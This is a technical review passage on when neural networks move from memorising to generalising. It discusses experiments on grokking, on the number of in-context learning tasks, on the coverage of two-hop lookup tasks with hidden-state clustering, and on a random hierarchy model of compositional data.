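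The amount of data needed also depended on the network's starting weights. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had first learned the full table kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

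Varma and colleagues' account also depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' million-step example of grokking used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. This would make their theory consistent with the example, but their experiments don't test it.

### When more data slows learning

In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks generalised sooner when they had more data, but So and colleagues found that this trend can reverse. Their networks fill in score tables defined by the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, in which each entry is the largest of three numbers: the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't; the entry above, minus 5; and the entry to the left, minus 5.

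With too few examples, the networks did not reach 98% accuracy within 50,000 weight updates. Once they had enough, adding more at first reduced the number of updates they needed. Beyond an intermediate training-set size, they needed more updates again, both to fit the training set and to generalise. That size depended on the network's depth, but the same pattern appeared at every depth tested, from three to eight layers. It also appeared when So and colleagues gave credit for individual entries, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

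On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, the number of updates fell and then levelled off as the training set grew, with no comparable slowdown up to 500,000 examples. Larger training sets did slow the networks down when they also had to write out the intermediate products.

The slowdown is in the number of weight updates, and larger sets still needed fewer passes through the data. Each update uses 160 examples, so 50,000 updates amount to 1,600 passes through a training set of 5,000 but 80 through one of 100,000. The averages also leave out runs that never reached the target, so training-set sizes with several failures could look faster than they were.

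### The random-suffix probe

To find out how much of the training effort went into memorising individual examples, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each score table and kept them fixed throughout training. No rule predicts the bits, so a network can learn them only by memorising them.

On small training sets, accuracy on the tables and on the suffixes rose at similar speeds, while accuracy on new tables stayed low. On larger sets, the networks fitted the much longer tables before the four-bit suffixes. Early in the rise,

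training accuracy on tables ≈ accuracy on new tables + training accuracy on suffixes.

For example, if a network got 30% of new tables and 20% of the training suffixes right, it would get about 50% of the training tables right. This suggests that the network learns the rule while it is still memorising. It could also explain why, near the size where generalisation begins, adding examples sometimes made the whole training set faster to fit, since a partly learned rule covers many examples at once.

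The suffixes took longer to memorise as N grew, so storing individual examples may contribute to the slowdown. But the suffix is a separate target, and its accuracy doesn't directly measure how much of the table the network has memorised. The two sides of the formula also match only at the start of the rise.

### Cellular automata and accidental clues

To find out why the slowdown depends on the task, So and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The network receives a row of 20 cells and must output the next eight rows. This format is the same for every rule, so output length can't explain differences in learning.

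They compared three rules. Rule 90 outputs 1 when the left and right neighbours differ, and Rule 150 outputs 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1. Rule 110 has no such simple description. It outputs 1 for five of the eight possible combinations of the three cells. For uniformly random inputs, the table shows how much knowing the best choice of zero, one, two or three cells reduces the one bit of uncertainty about a cell's next value.

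| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | Result with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 | Faster, then level |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Slower at large sizes |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rarely generalised |

Under Rule 110, always guessing 1 is right 62.5% of the time, and looking at one cell improves the guess. A network can therefore make progress before it learns the whole rule. Rules 90 and 150 don't allow this partial progress, because no single cell gives any information about the answer.

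However, a finite training set can contain clues by chance. In N random examples, the share of 1s in any position typically differs from 50% by about 50/√N percentage points, which is 1.6 points for 1,000 examples and 0.16 for 100,000. Small training sets therefore contain weak patterns that help a network start learning Rule 90, and these patterns weaken as the set grows.

So and colleagues tested the idea by training on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. If a row has 14 ones and a cell's left neighbour is 1, the right neighbour is 0, making the output 1, in only 6 of 19 cases (32%). When the left neighbour is 0, the output is 1 in 74% of cases, so a single neighbour now helps to predict the output. At large training-set sizes, networks trained on these rows learned Rule 90 in far fewer updates, even though the test still used uniformly random rows.

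In a second test, So and colleagues compared random training sets of 2,000 examples with sets balanced to remove all single-cell clues from the first step. Both had the same target rows. The balanced sets took longer to fit on average over nine runs, though balancing also changed other properties of the inputs. Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that accidental clues speed up learning on Rule 90. The team hasn't measured such clues in the alignment task, and it didn't measure anything inside the networks on either task.

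### Counting tasks instead of examples

Some experiments train Transformers for in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt without changing any weights. In these experiments, the data size that matters is the number of different training tasks. The prompts contain newly generated examples, so the network rarely sees the same prompt twice, but the examples all come from a limited set of tasks, which the network can memorise.

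Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. A task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers, and each example is an input x with the answer y = w·x plus noise. The prompt contains up to 16 examples. If the network knows that w must be one of M training tasks w₁, …, w_M, its best estimate is the weighted average

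ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the memorising solution. The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates w from the prompt alone and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has w = 4. After one example with x = 1 and y = 4, the memorising solution puts nearly all its weight on w = 3, while ridge regression estimates w as 4/1.25 = 3.2. After ten such examples, the ridge estimate rises to 40/10.25 ≈ 3.9, but the memorising solution's estimate stays at 3.

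Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer on 128 million prompts for each number of training tasks, M. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. As M increased further, its behaviour moved gradually towards ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task to locate a threshold within this gradual change. The extra prompts moved the network closer to memorisation below a certain number of tasks and closer to ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The direction changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps. They infer that the gradual change would become a true phase transition with unlimited prompts per task, but this is an extrapolation, because the measured curves are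 smooth.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold. Making this network wider or deeper raised its threshold. More weight decay lowered the larger network's threshold but also made its predictions worse.

Raventós and colleagues compared the answers and weights of networks on both sides of the threshold, but not their hidden representations. To compare weights, they moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and checked whether the training loss rose along the way. The loss rose a lot between a network trained on unlimited tasks and networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks, but not between the first network and those trained on many tasks. This shows that the weights changed too,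 but not how the networks' computations differed.

The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the range of directions of the training vectors w. Once the angle that sets the width of this range reached about 120 degrees, test loss became low even on vectors far outside the range. Changing the network's depth or the number of dimensions did not move this transition. With a narrower range, a network trained on many tasks could solve new tasks within the range but not outside it.

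### Modular arithmetic from a prompt

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) examines hidden representations. Each task is to compute z = ax + by modulo 29 with a different pair (a, b), so there are 841 tasks. The prompt contains up to 32 examples of x, y and z but never shows a or b.

Six-layer Transformers began to solve new tasks when trained on at least 256 tasks. As their accuracy on new tasks improved, their accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that they were replacing one method with another. At 256 tasks, the ability to solve new tasks appeared during training and then faded. The reported accuracies are the highest reached at any point in training across three seeds, so they show what the networks can achieve but not how reliably they achieve it.

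The networks that solved new tasks used two methods. In "ratio matching", the network finds an example in the prompt that is a multiple of the question, so if (1, 2) gives 5, then (3, 6) must give 15. In "modular regression", it combines several examples, so if (1, 2) and (3, 1) both give 5, then (4, 3) must give 10. Two-layer networks mostly used ratio matching, while four-layer networks switched to modular regression when the prompt contained enough examples.

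Both methods require multiplication modulo 29. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 27 × 27 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 29, so 4 has exponent 2. An attention head in the first layer of the two-layer network arranges numbers by these exponents. He and colleagues fed the network every pair (x, y) and plotted the head's output along its two main directions of variation. The points formed a circle made of smaller circles. The exponent of x determined which small circle a pair was on, and the exponent of y determined its position on that circle.

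In two networks trained on fewer tasks, which could not solve new ones, the corresponding plots lacked the circular shape and the attention patterns were less regular. He and colleagues compared representations on both sides of the threshold only by eye, in a few networks and in heads they had selected. The two plotted directions contain about 40% of the variance in the head's output, so some structure may lie outside the plot. The comparison can't show whether the circles and the ability to solve new tasks appear at the same number of training tasks, and He and colleagues did not remove the circles to test whether the ability depends on them.

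### Why there is a threshold

One explanation is that a network with limited capacity can't store too many tasks. The simplest theories use linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into positive weights. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), Lu and colleagues had shown that such a model changes from memorising to generalising when

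κ = number of tasks / number of dimensions

passes 1. The 2025 paper finds the same threshold when the training tasks are more similar to one another in some directions than in others, whatever tasks the test uses.

In eight dimensions, κ = 1 means eight tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than the lower end of Raventós and colleagues' range. Both thresholds grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the theory doesn't predict the value for a full Transformer, probably because eight layers can store far more tasks than a single simplified layer.

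Other theories of simplified models predict a more gradual change. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) calculates how a few numbers that summarise the attention matrices should change with the number of tasks. Measurements from trained matrices agreed with the calculation for 24 to 192 tasks in 24 dimensions, with one run per setting. As the number of tasks grew, the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones narrowed gradually. However, the smallest number of tasks already has κ = 1, so the measurements don't cover the region where linear attention would memorise.

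In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises as training continues if there are few training tasks, and falls steadily if there are many. The paper separates the two regimes at a chosen value of the gap between test and training performance, so the boundary is only approximate.

Another explanation is that the outcome depends on which solution forms first. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a one-layer Transformer a prompt of 100 labelled items, followed by one of the same items without its label. The network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. It learned to recall labels when the training data had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and to copy them, which also works for new items, when the data had far more. Near the threshold,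 some random seeds led to recall and others to copying, and few gave a result in between.

In their theory, the MLP memorises the labels while the attention head learns to copy them. At first, the copying mechanism grows at a rate proportional to

c / n,

where n is the number of items in the prompt and c is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. Before training, c is about 0.5. If the MLP has reduced it to 0.05, copying develops ten times more slowly, and if it reaches zero first, copying never develops. Additional items slow down memorisation and so give the attention head more time. The network doesn't have to run out of capacity for this to happen.

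Nguyen and Reddy measured the accuracy of both methods across the threshold. Their equations describe the strengths of the attention operations in a simplified version of the network, which reproduces the same sharp change.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict which solution a network will learn without modelling the network's parts. They assume that training favours solutions that predict the training data well and penalises complex ones. The memorising solution predicts the training tasks better, but its complexity, and so its penalty, grows with each additional task. Varma and colleagues make a similar argument about examples rather than tasks.

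Their formula, with three adjustable numbers, closely matched the answers of Transformers in linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. It also reproduced how networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalise and later memorise. This is strong evidence about behaviour on both sides of the threshold, but it provides no evidence about changes inside the networks because the method uses only their outputs.

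### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that limited capacity and competition in speed can each produce a threshold, at different numbers of tasks. Each task is a Markov chain that generates sequences from ten possible symbols. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so a 10 × 10 table of probabilities defines each chain. They trained a two-layer Transformer on sequences from K chains.

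The network can predict the next symbol in a sequence, even one from a new chain, by using an induction head to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If the sequence comes from one of the K training chains, the network can instead identify that chain and use its memorised table. In this memorising circuit, the second attention layer averages information over the whole sequence into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the predictions followed the other chain, so the network uses the vector to make its predictions.

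They measured how strongly the second layer attends to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Across a wide range of K, high values coincided with predictions that matched the general solution. The lower threshold, about 94 chains, is the number at which this measure passes a chosen level at some time during training. Near this threshold, the measure jumps from low to high with few values in between. In 64 runs with 94 chains, some networks formed the attention head early, and others still had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

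Of the experiments on the number of tasks, this experiment gives the clearest measurement of an internal change across a threshold. Each seed has its own threshold, and Gibson and colleagues aligned the curves at that point before plotting them together, so an average at fixed K would look less steep. The internal change and the change in loss clearly go together, but the experiment can't detect a small difference in K between them because the threshold was defined by the internal measure and no separate one was located from the loss.

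Gibson and colleagues then tested for a cause by moving the threshold without changing the data. The induction head takes about the same time to form at every K above the threshold, while memorisation slows as K grows. Slowing the part of training that builds the head should therefore raise the threshold, and doing so roughly doubled it. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold. The exact factors are uncertain because there were only four seeds, but both shifts are large and in the predicted direction.

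Above 94 chains, networks generalise first but eventually memorise if training continues. The time before they do so grows as

1 / (K₂ − K)²,

where K₂ is an upper threshold. Gibson and colleagues estimate K₂ at about 7,000 chains, so going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 would make the general solution last about four times as long. Above K₂, memorisation should never win. They inferred this limit from the trend, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorise. A second estimate, from the share of chains memorised, gave about 5,000.

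The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. Raventós and colleagues' threshold is more like the upper threshold than the lower one, because they also defined it by whether further training data moves the network towards memorisation.

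A network can produce the general solution without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues prevented such a head from forming by forcing the second layer to attend equally to all positions. Networks with hidden vectors of about 100 numbers, enough to hold a chain's whole table, still changed from memorising to generalising as K grew.

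## Hidden states cluster when examples share enough contexts

Arithmetic has regularities that a network can exploit. Numbers have an order that embeddings can copy, and swapping the inputs of a sum doesn't change the answer. Chang and colleagues removed such regularities by filling their lookup tables at random. A network can then generalise only by treating inputs that behave alike as interchangeable. This makes it possible to calculate how many examples are enough and to predict which hidden states should end up close together.

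### The two-hop task

The basic task is the chain of two lookup tables described earlier. For three input symbols, x₁, x₂ and x₃, drawn from a set of n tokens, the tables f₁ and f₂ give a hidden symbol b and then the answer:

b = f₁(x₁, x₂), answer = f₂(b, x₃).

The network sees the three inputs and the answer, but never b.

With n = 50, each table has 2,500 entries and there are 125,000 possible inputs. Chang and colleagues set aside 30% of the entries in each table and train only on inputs that use the other 70% at both steps. About 0.7 × 0.7 × 125,000 = 61,250 inputs qualify, and the training set is a random sample of N of them. The main test uses 2,000 "in-domain" inputs, whose two table entries both occurred in training but never together. Each of the 2,000 control inputs needs at least one entry that never occurred in training. Because the tables are random, the training data doesn't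 determine the answers to the control inputs, and guessing is right 2% of the time.

The standard network has the GPT-2 architecture, with eight layers and 96 million parameters, and starts from random weights.

### Which inputs the training set covers

Suppose the first table turns the pairs AB, CD and EF into the same hidden symbol. All three pairs then give the same answer when followed by the same symbol. The network can learn this only from the training data. The table below shows the answers in an invented training set, with a dash for each input missing from the set.

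| First two symbols | Followed by P | Followed by Q | Followed by R | Followed by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | K | L | – | – |
| CD | K | L | M | – |
| EF | – | – | M | O |

AB and CD give the same answer when followed by P and when followed by Q. If they are interchangeable, AB followed by R must give M, as CD followed by R does. CD and EF have only R in common, but if one match is enough, the whole table can be filled in. AB followed by S must then give O, as EF followed by S does, because CD links AB to EF even though those two have no third symbol in common.

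Chang and colleagues call two fragments of an input functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training set and give the same answer in every one. The context is the rest of the input, which here is the third symbol. They define a substitution graph in which every possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swapping one fragment for a k-equivalent one turns the first input into the second. The k-coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs connected to a training example by some path. Substitution cannot determine the answer for inputs outside this set.

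In the example, all five missing inputs lie in the 1-coverage. For k = 2, the single match between CD and EF is not enough, so only AB followed by R remains covered. Adding one training example, EF followed by Q, supplies the second match and brings the last three missing inputs into coverage at once.

Multiple matching contexts are stronger evidence than one that two pairs share a hidden symbol. With 50 tokens, two pairs with different hidden symbols agree by chance in 2% of contexts, but in both of two given contexts only 0.04% of the time.

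Real networks seem to need stronger evidence than 1-coverage requires. With N = 5,000 training examples, every in-domain test input lay in the 1-coverage, but the trained networks failed the test. Chang and colleagues therefore recorded the largest k at which each test input was covered and grouped the inputs by this value. They then trained a network on 10,000 examples for 50,000 epochs and tracked its accuracy on each group. The network learned inputs with high k much sooner than those with low k, and its accuracy stayed at chance on the control set.

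The experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared contexts from the effect of frequency. A pair that occurs often in the training set tends to share more contexts with other pairs, and the network also trains on it more. Varying the number of shared contexts while holding each pair's frequency fixed would separate the two effects.

### How much data full coverage takes

Chang and colleagues prove that a learner that answers correctly throughout the k-coverage gets every in-domain input right, with high probability, once

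N ≳ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of at least 2, they also prove that on some two-hop tasks a training set between about n² and this size almost certainly leaves gaps, so the exponent can't be lowered.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, an earlier version of the same work, derive the exponent more simply, treating all n³ inputs as available for training:

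1. A random training set contains any particular input with probability of about N/n³.
2. Two pairs with the same hidden symbol both occur with a particular third symbol with probability (N/n³)². There are n third symbols, so the expected number of shared contexts is μ = N²/n⁵.
3. When μ is small, the chance of at least k shared contexts is about μ^k/k!.
4. There are n² pairs and n hidden symbols, so about n pairs have the same one. Draw a line between two of these pairs if they share at least k contexts. The learner can treat the whole group as interchangeable if the lines connect it, because a chain of matches is enough.
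5. In a random graph, n points become connected when the chance of each line passes (ln n)/n. Setting μ^k/k! equal to this and dropping the slowly varying factors gives (N²/n⁵)^k ≈ 1/n, and so N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

This derivation treats the lines as independent, but they aren't, because a pair that occurs often is more likely to share contexts with all the others. The later proof allows for this by using results on random intersection graphs, in which two points are joined if they have enough items in common, and it gives the same exponent. For k = 1 there is also a more direct reason for n², since each of the n² pairs has to occur in training at least once before a learner can have any information about it.

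The same mathematics suggests why a learning curve could be steep. The average number of lines per pair grows as N^(2k), so for k = 2, doubling the data multiplies it by 16. If that average is ln n + α, the theorem behind the proof gives a probability of

exp(−e^(−α))

that a large group is connected. For k = 2 and a group of 50 pairs, this probability goes from 10% to 90% as N rises by about 19%. For 200 pairs, it takes about 14% more data. The change therefore gets narrower as the problem grows, as a phase transition should, but very slowly. This applies to an ideal learner that trusts exactly k matches.

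### The jump near 20,000 examples

Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and measured test accuracy at training-set sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. They took each measurement 100 epochs after the network had fitted 99% of its training examples. Accuracy went from failure to complete success near 20,000 examples, which is about a third of all in-domain inputs.

How much evidence does that provide? With 30% of each table set aside, a hidden symbol has about 35 usable pairs and 35 usable third symbols. Two pairs in the same group therefore share, on average,

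35 × (N / 61,250)²

contexts. This comes to 0.2 at 5,000 examples, 0.9 at 10,000, 2.1 at 15,000 and 3.7 at 20,000. By a rough calculation that allows for rarely seen pairs, 10,000 examples already put more than 90% of in-domain inputs in the 2-coverage. If networks readily accepted two matches, they should do well at that size. Instead they need more evidence, more training time, or both. The long run on 10,000 examples shows that time matters, because accuracy on weakly supported inputs was still improving after tens of thousands of epochs. The figure of 20,000 therefore marks where generalisation becomes fast, and a longer budget would probably lower it.

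The batch size may also sharpen the jump. Each weight update uses up to 16,384 examples, so a smaller training set needs only one update per epoch. Over 100 epochs, the model gets 100 updates with 15,000 examples but about 200 with 20,000, because the leftover examples form a second, smaller batch. The number of updates doubles exactly where accuracy jumps. Training with the same number of updates at both sizes would show how much this doubling contributes.

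Chang and colleagues call the jump a sharp phase transition, but they plot it only for 50 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the jump narrows as n grows. Bi and colleagues tried to test that for modular addition.

### Measured exponents

Chang and colleagues tested the predicted growth by measuring the required training-set size for 50 to 200 tokens. They also used two longer tasks: "parallel two-hop", which turns two separate pairs of inputs into two hidden symbols and combines those in a third table, and "three-hop", which chains three tables. For comparison, they included Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary along the sequence instead of using attention. The table gives the exponent c in N ∝ n^c.

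| Network | Two-hop | Parallel two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 68 million parameters | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| GPT-2, 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Mamba | 2.00 | – | – |

For the 96-million-parameter network, the main plot gives 2.43 and 2.58 for the two longer tasks instead of 2.35 and 2.50. Chang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The Mamba figure covers only 50 to 100 tokens, because training became unstable with more.

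The two-hop exponent of 2.26 is almost exactly the prediction for k = 2, and the measurements agree with the theory's range, but they can't identify k. Over a fourfold range of n, the required data grows 16-fold with an exponent of 2 and only 32-fold with an exponent of 2.5. Each required size may be up to 25% too high, and an error that large at one end of the range would shift the slope between the end points by about 0.2. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the success criterion gave exponents from 2.06 to 2.21. The coverage estimate for 50 tokens also suggests that two matches are too few for networks trained this briefly.

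The result for model size is firmer. With about 20 times as many parameters, the amount of data a network needed grew just as fast with n. The effect of extra steps is less consistent. The exponent was higher for the three-hop task than for the two-hop task at every model size, but in the largest network it was lower for the parallel task than for the two-hop task. The theorem doesn't cover the three-hop or parallel task.

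### Clusters of interchangeable pairs

If a network treats pairs as interchangeable, its hidden vectors for them should be similar. Chang and colleagues looked for this similarity in the network trained on 10,000 examples for 50,000 epochs. They grouped test inputs by hidden symbol and computed the cosine gap, which is larger when the groups are more distinct. The table shows the largest gap at any layer and position.

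| Largest k at which the input is covered | Cosine gap |
|---|---|
| Not covered | 0.00 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 or more | 0.50 |

The clusters form in the lower layers at the position of the second symbol. In GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector there can't depend on the third symbol and can't yet encode the answer. Measuring separation at this position avoids the main problem with measuring it in the last layer, where good accuracy guarantees separable classes. Since all four rows come from one network, differences in training length or starting weights can't explain the trend. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also reports that, in Transformers trained from scratch on symbolic questions, successful reasoning correlates with clusters in cosine similarity.

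Chang and colleagues used causal tracing to check whether the network relies on these vectors. They ran it on one input, then on a second in which a pair with a different hidden symbol replaced the first two symbols. They copied a single hidden vector from the second run into the first and measured

(p_patched − p_first) / (p_second − p_first),

where each p is the probability given to the second input's answer. A value of 1 means that copying this one vector changes the prediction as much as changing the input, and 0 means that it has no effect.

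At the second symbol's position, the effect was 0.88 to 0.96 in the first layer and 0.75 to 0.91 in the second. From the third layer on, it was close to zero at that position and large at the third symbol's position. By the third layer, the network has evidently moved the information about the first two symbols to the third symbol's position to combine it with the third.

This shows where the information travels, but the clusters may not be what determines the answer. The copied vector contains all the network's information at that position, including which two symbols it was given, so copying it would also change the answer of a network that had memorised each pair separately. A sharper test would copy the vector from a different pair with the same hidden symbol and check that the answer stays correct. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* comes closer to this test, using "cross-query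 semantic patching" to look for intermediate representations that the network can reuse across questions.

The two measurements also don't match. Chang and colleagues illustrate the clusters with a plot from the third layer at the second symbol's position, where copying the vector had almost no effect. They may have numbered the layers differently in the two analyses. If they didn't, the plotted clusters are left over from information that the network has already passed on, like the object counts that probes could still read from image Transformers after the counts had stopped affecting the answer.

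### The missing sweep over training-set size

The clusters and the jump in accuracy come from different experiments. The cosine gaps come from a network trained on 10,000 examples for 50,000 epochs, while the jump near 20,000 examples comes from networks tested 100 epochs after fitting. Clusters can therefore form with about half the data at which accuracy jumps, given enough training time. These experiments don't show how the cosine gap changes between 10,000 and 20,000 examples when the amount of training is held fixed.

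Chang and colleagues state that their analyses give consistent results when the training-set size varies. But their additional experiments vary the number of tokens or the task, and train each network on the training-set size required for that setting. With 70, 100, 150 and 200 tokens, the largest gaps for covered inputs were 0.46, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.50, against at most 0.01 for uncovered ones. On the longer tasks, grouping by a hidden symbol gave gaps from 0.33 to 0.77. Networks trained on the required amount of data thus reliably have clusters. The comparison includes no networks trained on slightly less data, so we can't tell whether the clusters appear abruptly at the required size.

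Within the single network, separation rose in steps from 0.28 to 0.50 as the evidence grew stronger. The average number of shared contexts rises smoothly with N, so if the same relation holds between networks, separation could grow gradually while accuracy jumps. Measuring separation in the networks that Chang and colleagues had already trained for the accuracy curve would show whether it does.

### High accuracy without the expected clusters

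In a variant that Chang and colleagues call the non-tree task, the second symbol still helps determine the hidden symbol b, but it also enters the second table directly. Two pairs with the same b are therefore interchangeable only if their second symbols also match.

This leaves pairs in the non-tree task very little evidence to share. With 50 tokens and complete tables, a pair has on average only about one interchangeable partner, compared with about 50 in the two-hop task. The jump disappears as a result. Under the usual budget, networks didn't reach full accuracy even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 in-domain inputs. The 1.5-billion-parameter network did no better, and Mamba showed a similar pattern.

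One network trained on 50,000 examples did reach 96% accuracy after 36,000 epochs. This is the network described earlier, whose vectors clustered by b and the second symbol together (a cosine gap of 0.18) but not by b alone. It had therefore learned the task without forming a common representation of b.

Causal tracing supports the same conclusion. In the two-hop network, copying the vector at the first symbol's position had no effect in any layer, because the second position had already combined the two symbols. In the non-tree network, copying the vector at the first position had an effect of about 0.75 in the lowest two layers, compared with only 0.2 to 0.25 for the second position. The later computation apparently uses both symbols separately.

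The gap of 0.18 needs a control, though. All inputs in one of these finer groups have the same second symbol, and many also have the same first symbol, so their vectors would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing about b. Grouping by the second symbol alone and excluding comparisons between identical pairs would show how much of the gap reflects learning.

### Choosing the classes to measure

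The non-tree result shows that a poorly chosen measure can miss the internal changes that accompany a jump in accuracy. A researcher who knew how the task was built would naturally measure separation by b. On the non-tree task, that measure would stay near zero while accuracy rose to 96%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that nothing inside the network had changed.

It is better to define classes by functional equivalence, grouping fragments that give the same answer in every context. This means grouping them by b alone in the two-hop task and by b together with the second symbol in the non-tree task. An experimenter can work out these classes from the task before training any network, which avoids choosing whichever labels happen to separate best. Coverage is another reason to keep the test inputs fixed across training-set sizes. If the experimenter measured only covered inputs,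 weakly supported ones would join the set as N grew and lower the average gap.

The classes should also not depend on whether a hidden symbol is readable as a token. The logit lens, a common way of reading hidden states, applies the network's output matrix to an intermediate vector and ranks the tokens by score. In a two-hop network trained on 10,000 examples for 40,000 epochs, the correct b ranked hundreds of places or more below the top at every layer and position. Chang and colleagues then used the same table for both steps and added all 2,500 examples of the first step alone. With these changes, the correct b ranked first at the second symbol's position from the third layer up. A measure that compares vectors with one another can find the structure in the first network that the logit lens would have missed.

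### Writing out the intermediate step

Longer chains of reasoning need much more training data when the network has to work out every step internally. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two to four steps and found that the required data grew exponentially with the number of steps. Curriculum learning, which presents training material in a planned order, reduced the amount of data needed but didn't eliminate this growth.

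Chain-of-thought training, which teaches the network to write down the hidden symbols before the answer, reduces the amount of data required. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the exponent from 2.26 to 2.09 for two hops and from 2.58 to 1.76 for three. For five hops, the exponent with this training was 1.80. Going from 50 to 200 tokens on the three-hop task would therefore multiply the required data by about 11 instead of 36. Their explanation is that writing the symbols turns the chain into a series of single lookups, so the network no longer has to infer from the answers which inputs are interchangeable.

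However, an exponent below 2 can't hold for arbitrarily large token sets. Each table has n² entries, and because they are random, the network has to see nearly all the ones it will need. The exponents of 1.76 and 1.80 describe growth over the range that Chang and colleagues tested, but probably not the eventual growth rate.

Chain-of-thought training also improved accuracy on the non-tree task, but not to 100%, even under conditions where the two-hop networks reached 100%. In every layer, even the vectors at the position where the network had just written b clustered more strongly by b and the second symbol together than by b alone. In the two-hop task, adding the second symbol to the grouping made little difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that the non-tree data still gives too little evidence that pairs with the same b belong together. The second lookup is also much larger in the non-tree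 task because it depends on b, the second symbol and the third, which makes 125,000 combinations instead of 2,500. Writing down b does not reduce that number.

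## Hierarchical data: one threshold for each level of structure

In Chang and colleagues' task, symbols are interchangeable at only one level, because two pairs either have the same hidden symbol or they don't. Text and images have structure at several levels. In text, letters form words and words form phrases, and there are different ways to express the same thing at each level. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues built an artificial task with such levels, the random hierarchy model, and calculated how many examples a deep network needs to learn it (*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, 2023).

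### A grammar with synonyms

Each input starts as a class label. One rule replaces the label with a string of s high-level features, further rules replace each of those with s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of s^L symbols and must predict the class. Each label or feature has m interchangeable replacement strings, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random for every new input.

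Suppose class X can become AB or BA, A can become pp or qr, and B can become pq or rr. The input qrpq then belongs to class X, because qr stands for A and pq stands for B. Replacing qr with pp doesn't change the class, so qr and pp are functionally equivalent.

The experimenter draws the rules at random and then keeps them fixed. No two features can produce the same string, so each string can be traced back to one feature and each input belongs to only one class.

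The number of possible inputs grows very quickly as levels are added. With three levels, 8 classes, 8 possible features at every level, and 8 synonymous two-symbol strings for each class or feature, an input has only eight symbols, but there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. A network that recognises synonyms can reduce the eight symbols to four features, then to two, and then to the class.

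### When synonyms stand out from sampling noise

The input doesn't mark which strings are synonyms, but within each class, synonyms occur equally often because the choice between them doesn't depend on higher levels of the hierarchy. Strings that stand for different features usually have different frequencies. A learner can therefore group synonyms by counting, once it has enough examples to measure these frequencies.

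Take the first string of an input, and let v be the number of possible features at each level. The derivation compares two quantities:

1. **Signal.** Starting from a given class, L successive choices among m rules determine the string, which gives m^L equally likely routes. They lead to mv different strings, so each string has m^L/(mv) routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about the square root of this average. As a proportion of the average, the variation is √(mv/m^L).
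2. **Noise.** In a training set of N examples, about N/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and start with a given string, where n_c is the number of classes. Chance changes a count of this size by about its square root, or √(n_c·m·v/N) as a proportion.

The two are equal when

N = P* = n_c · m^L.

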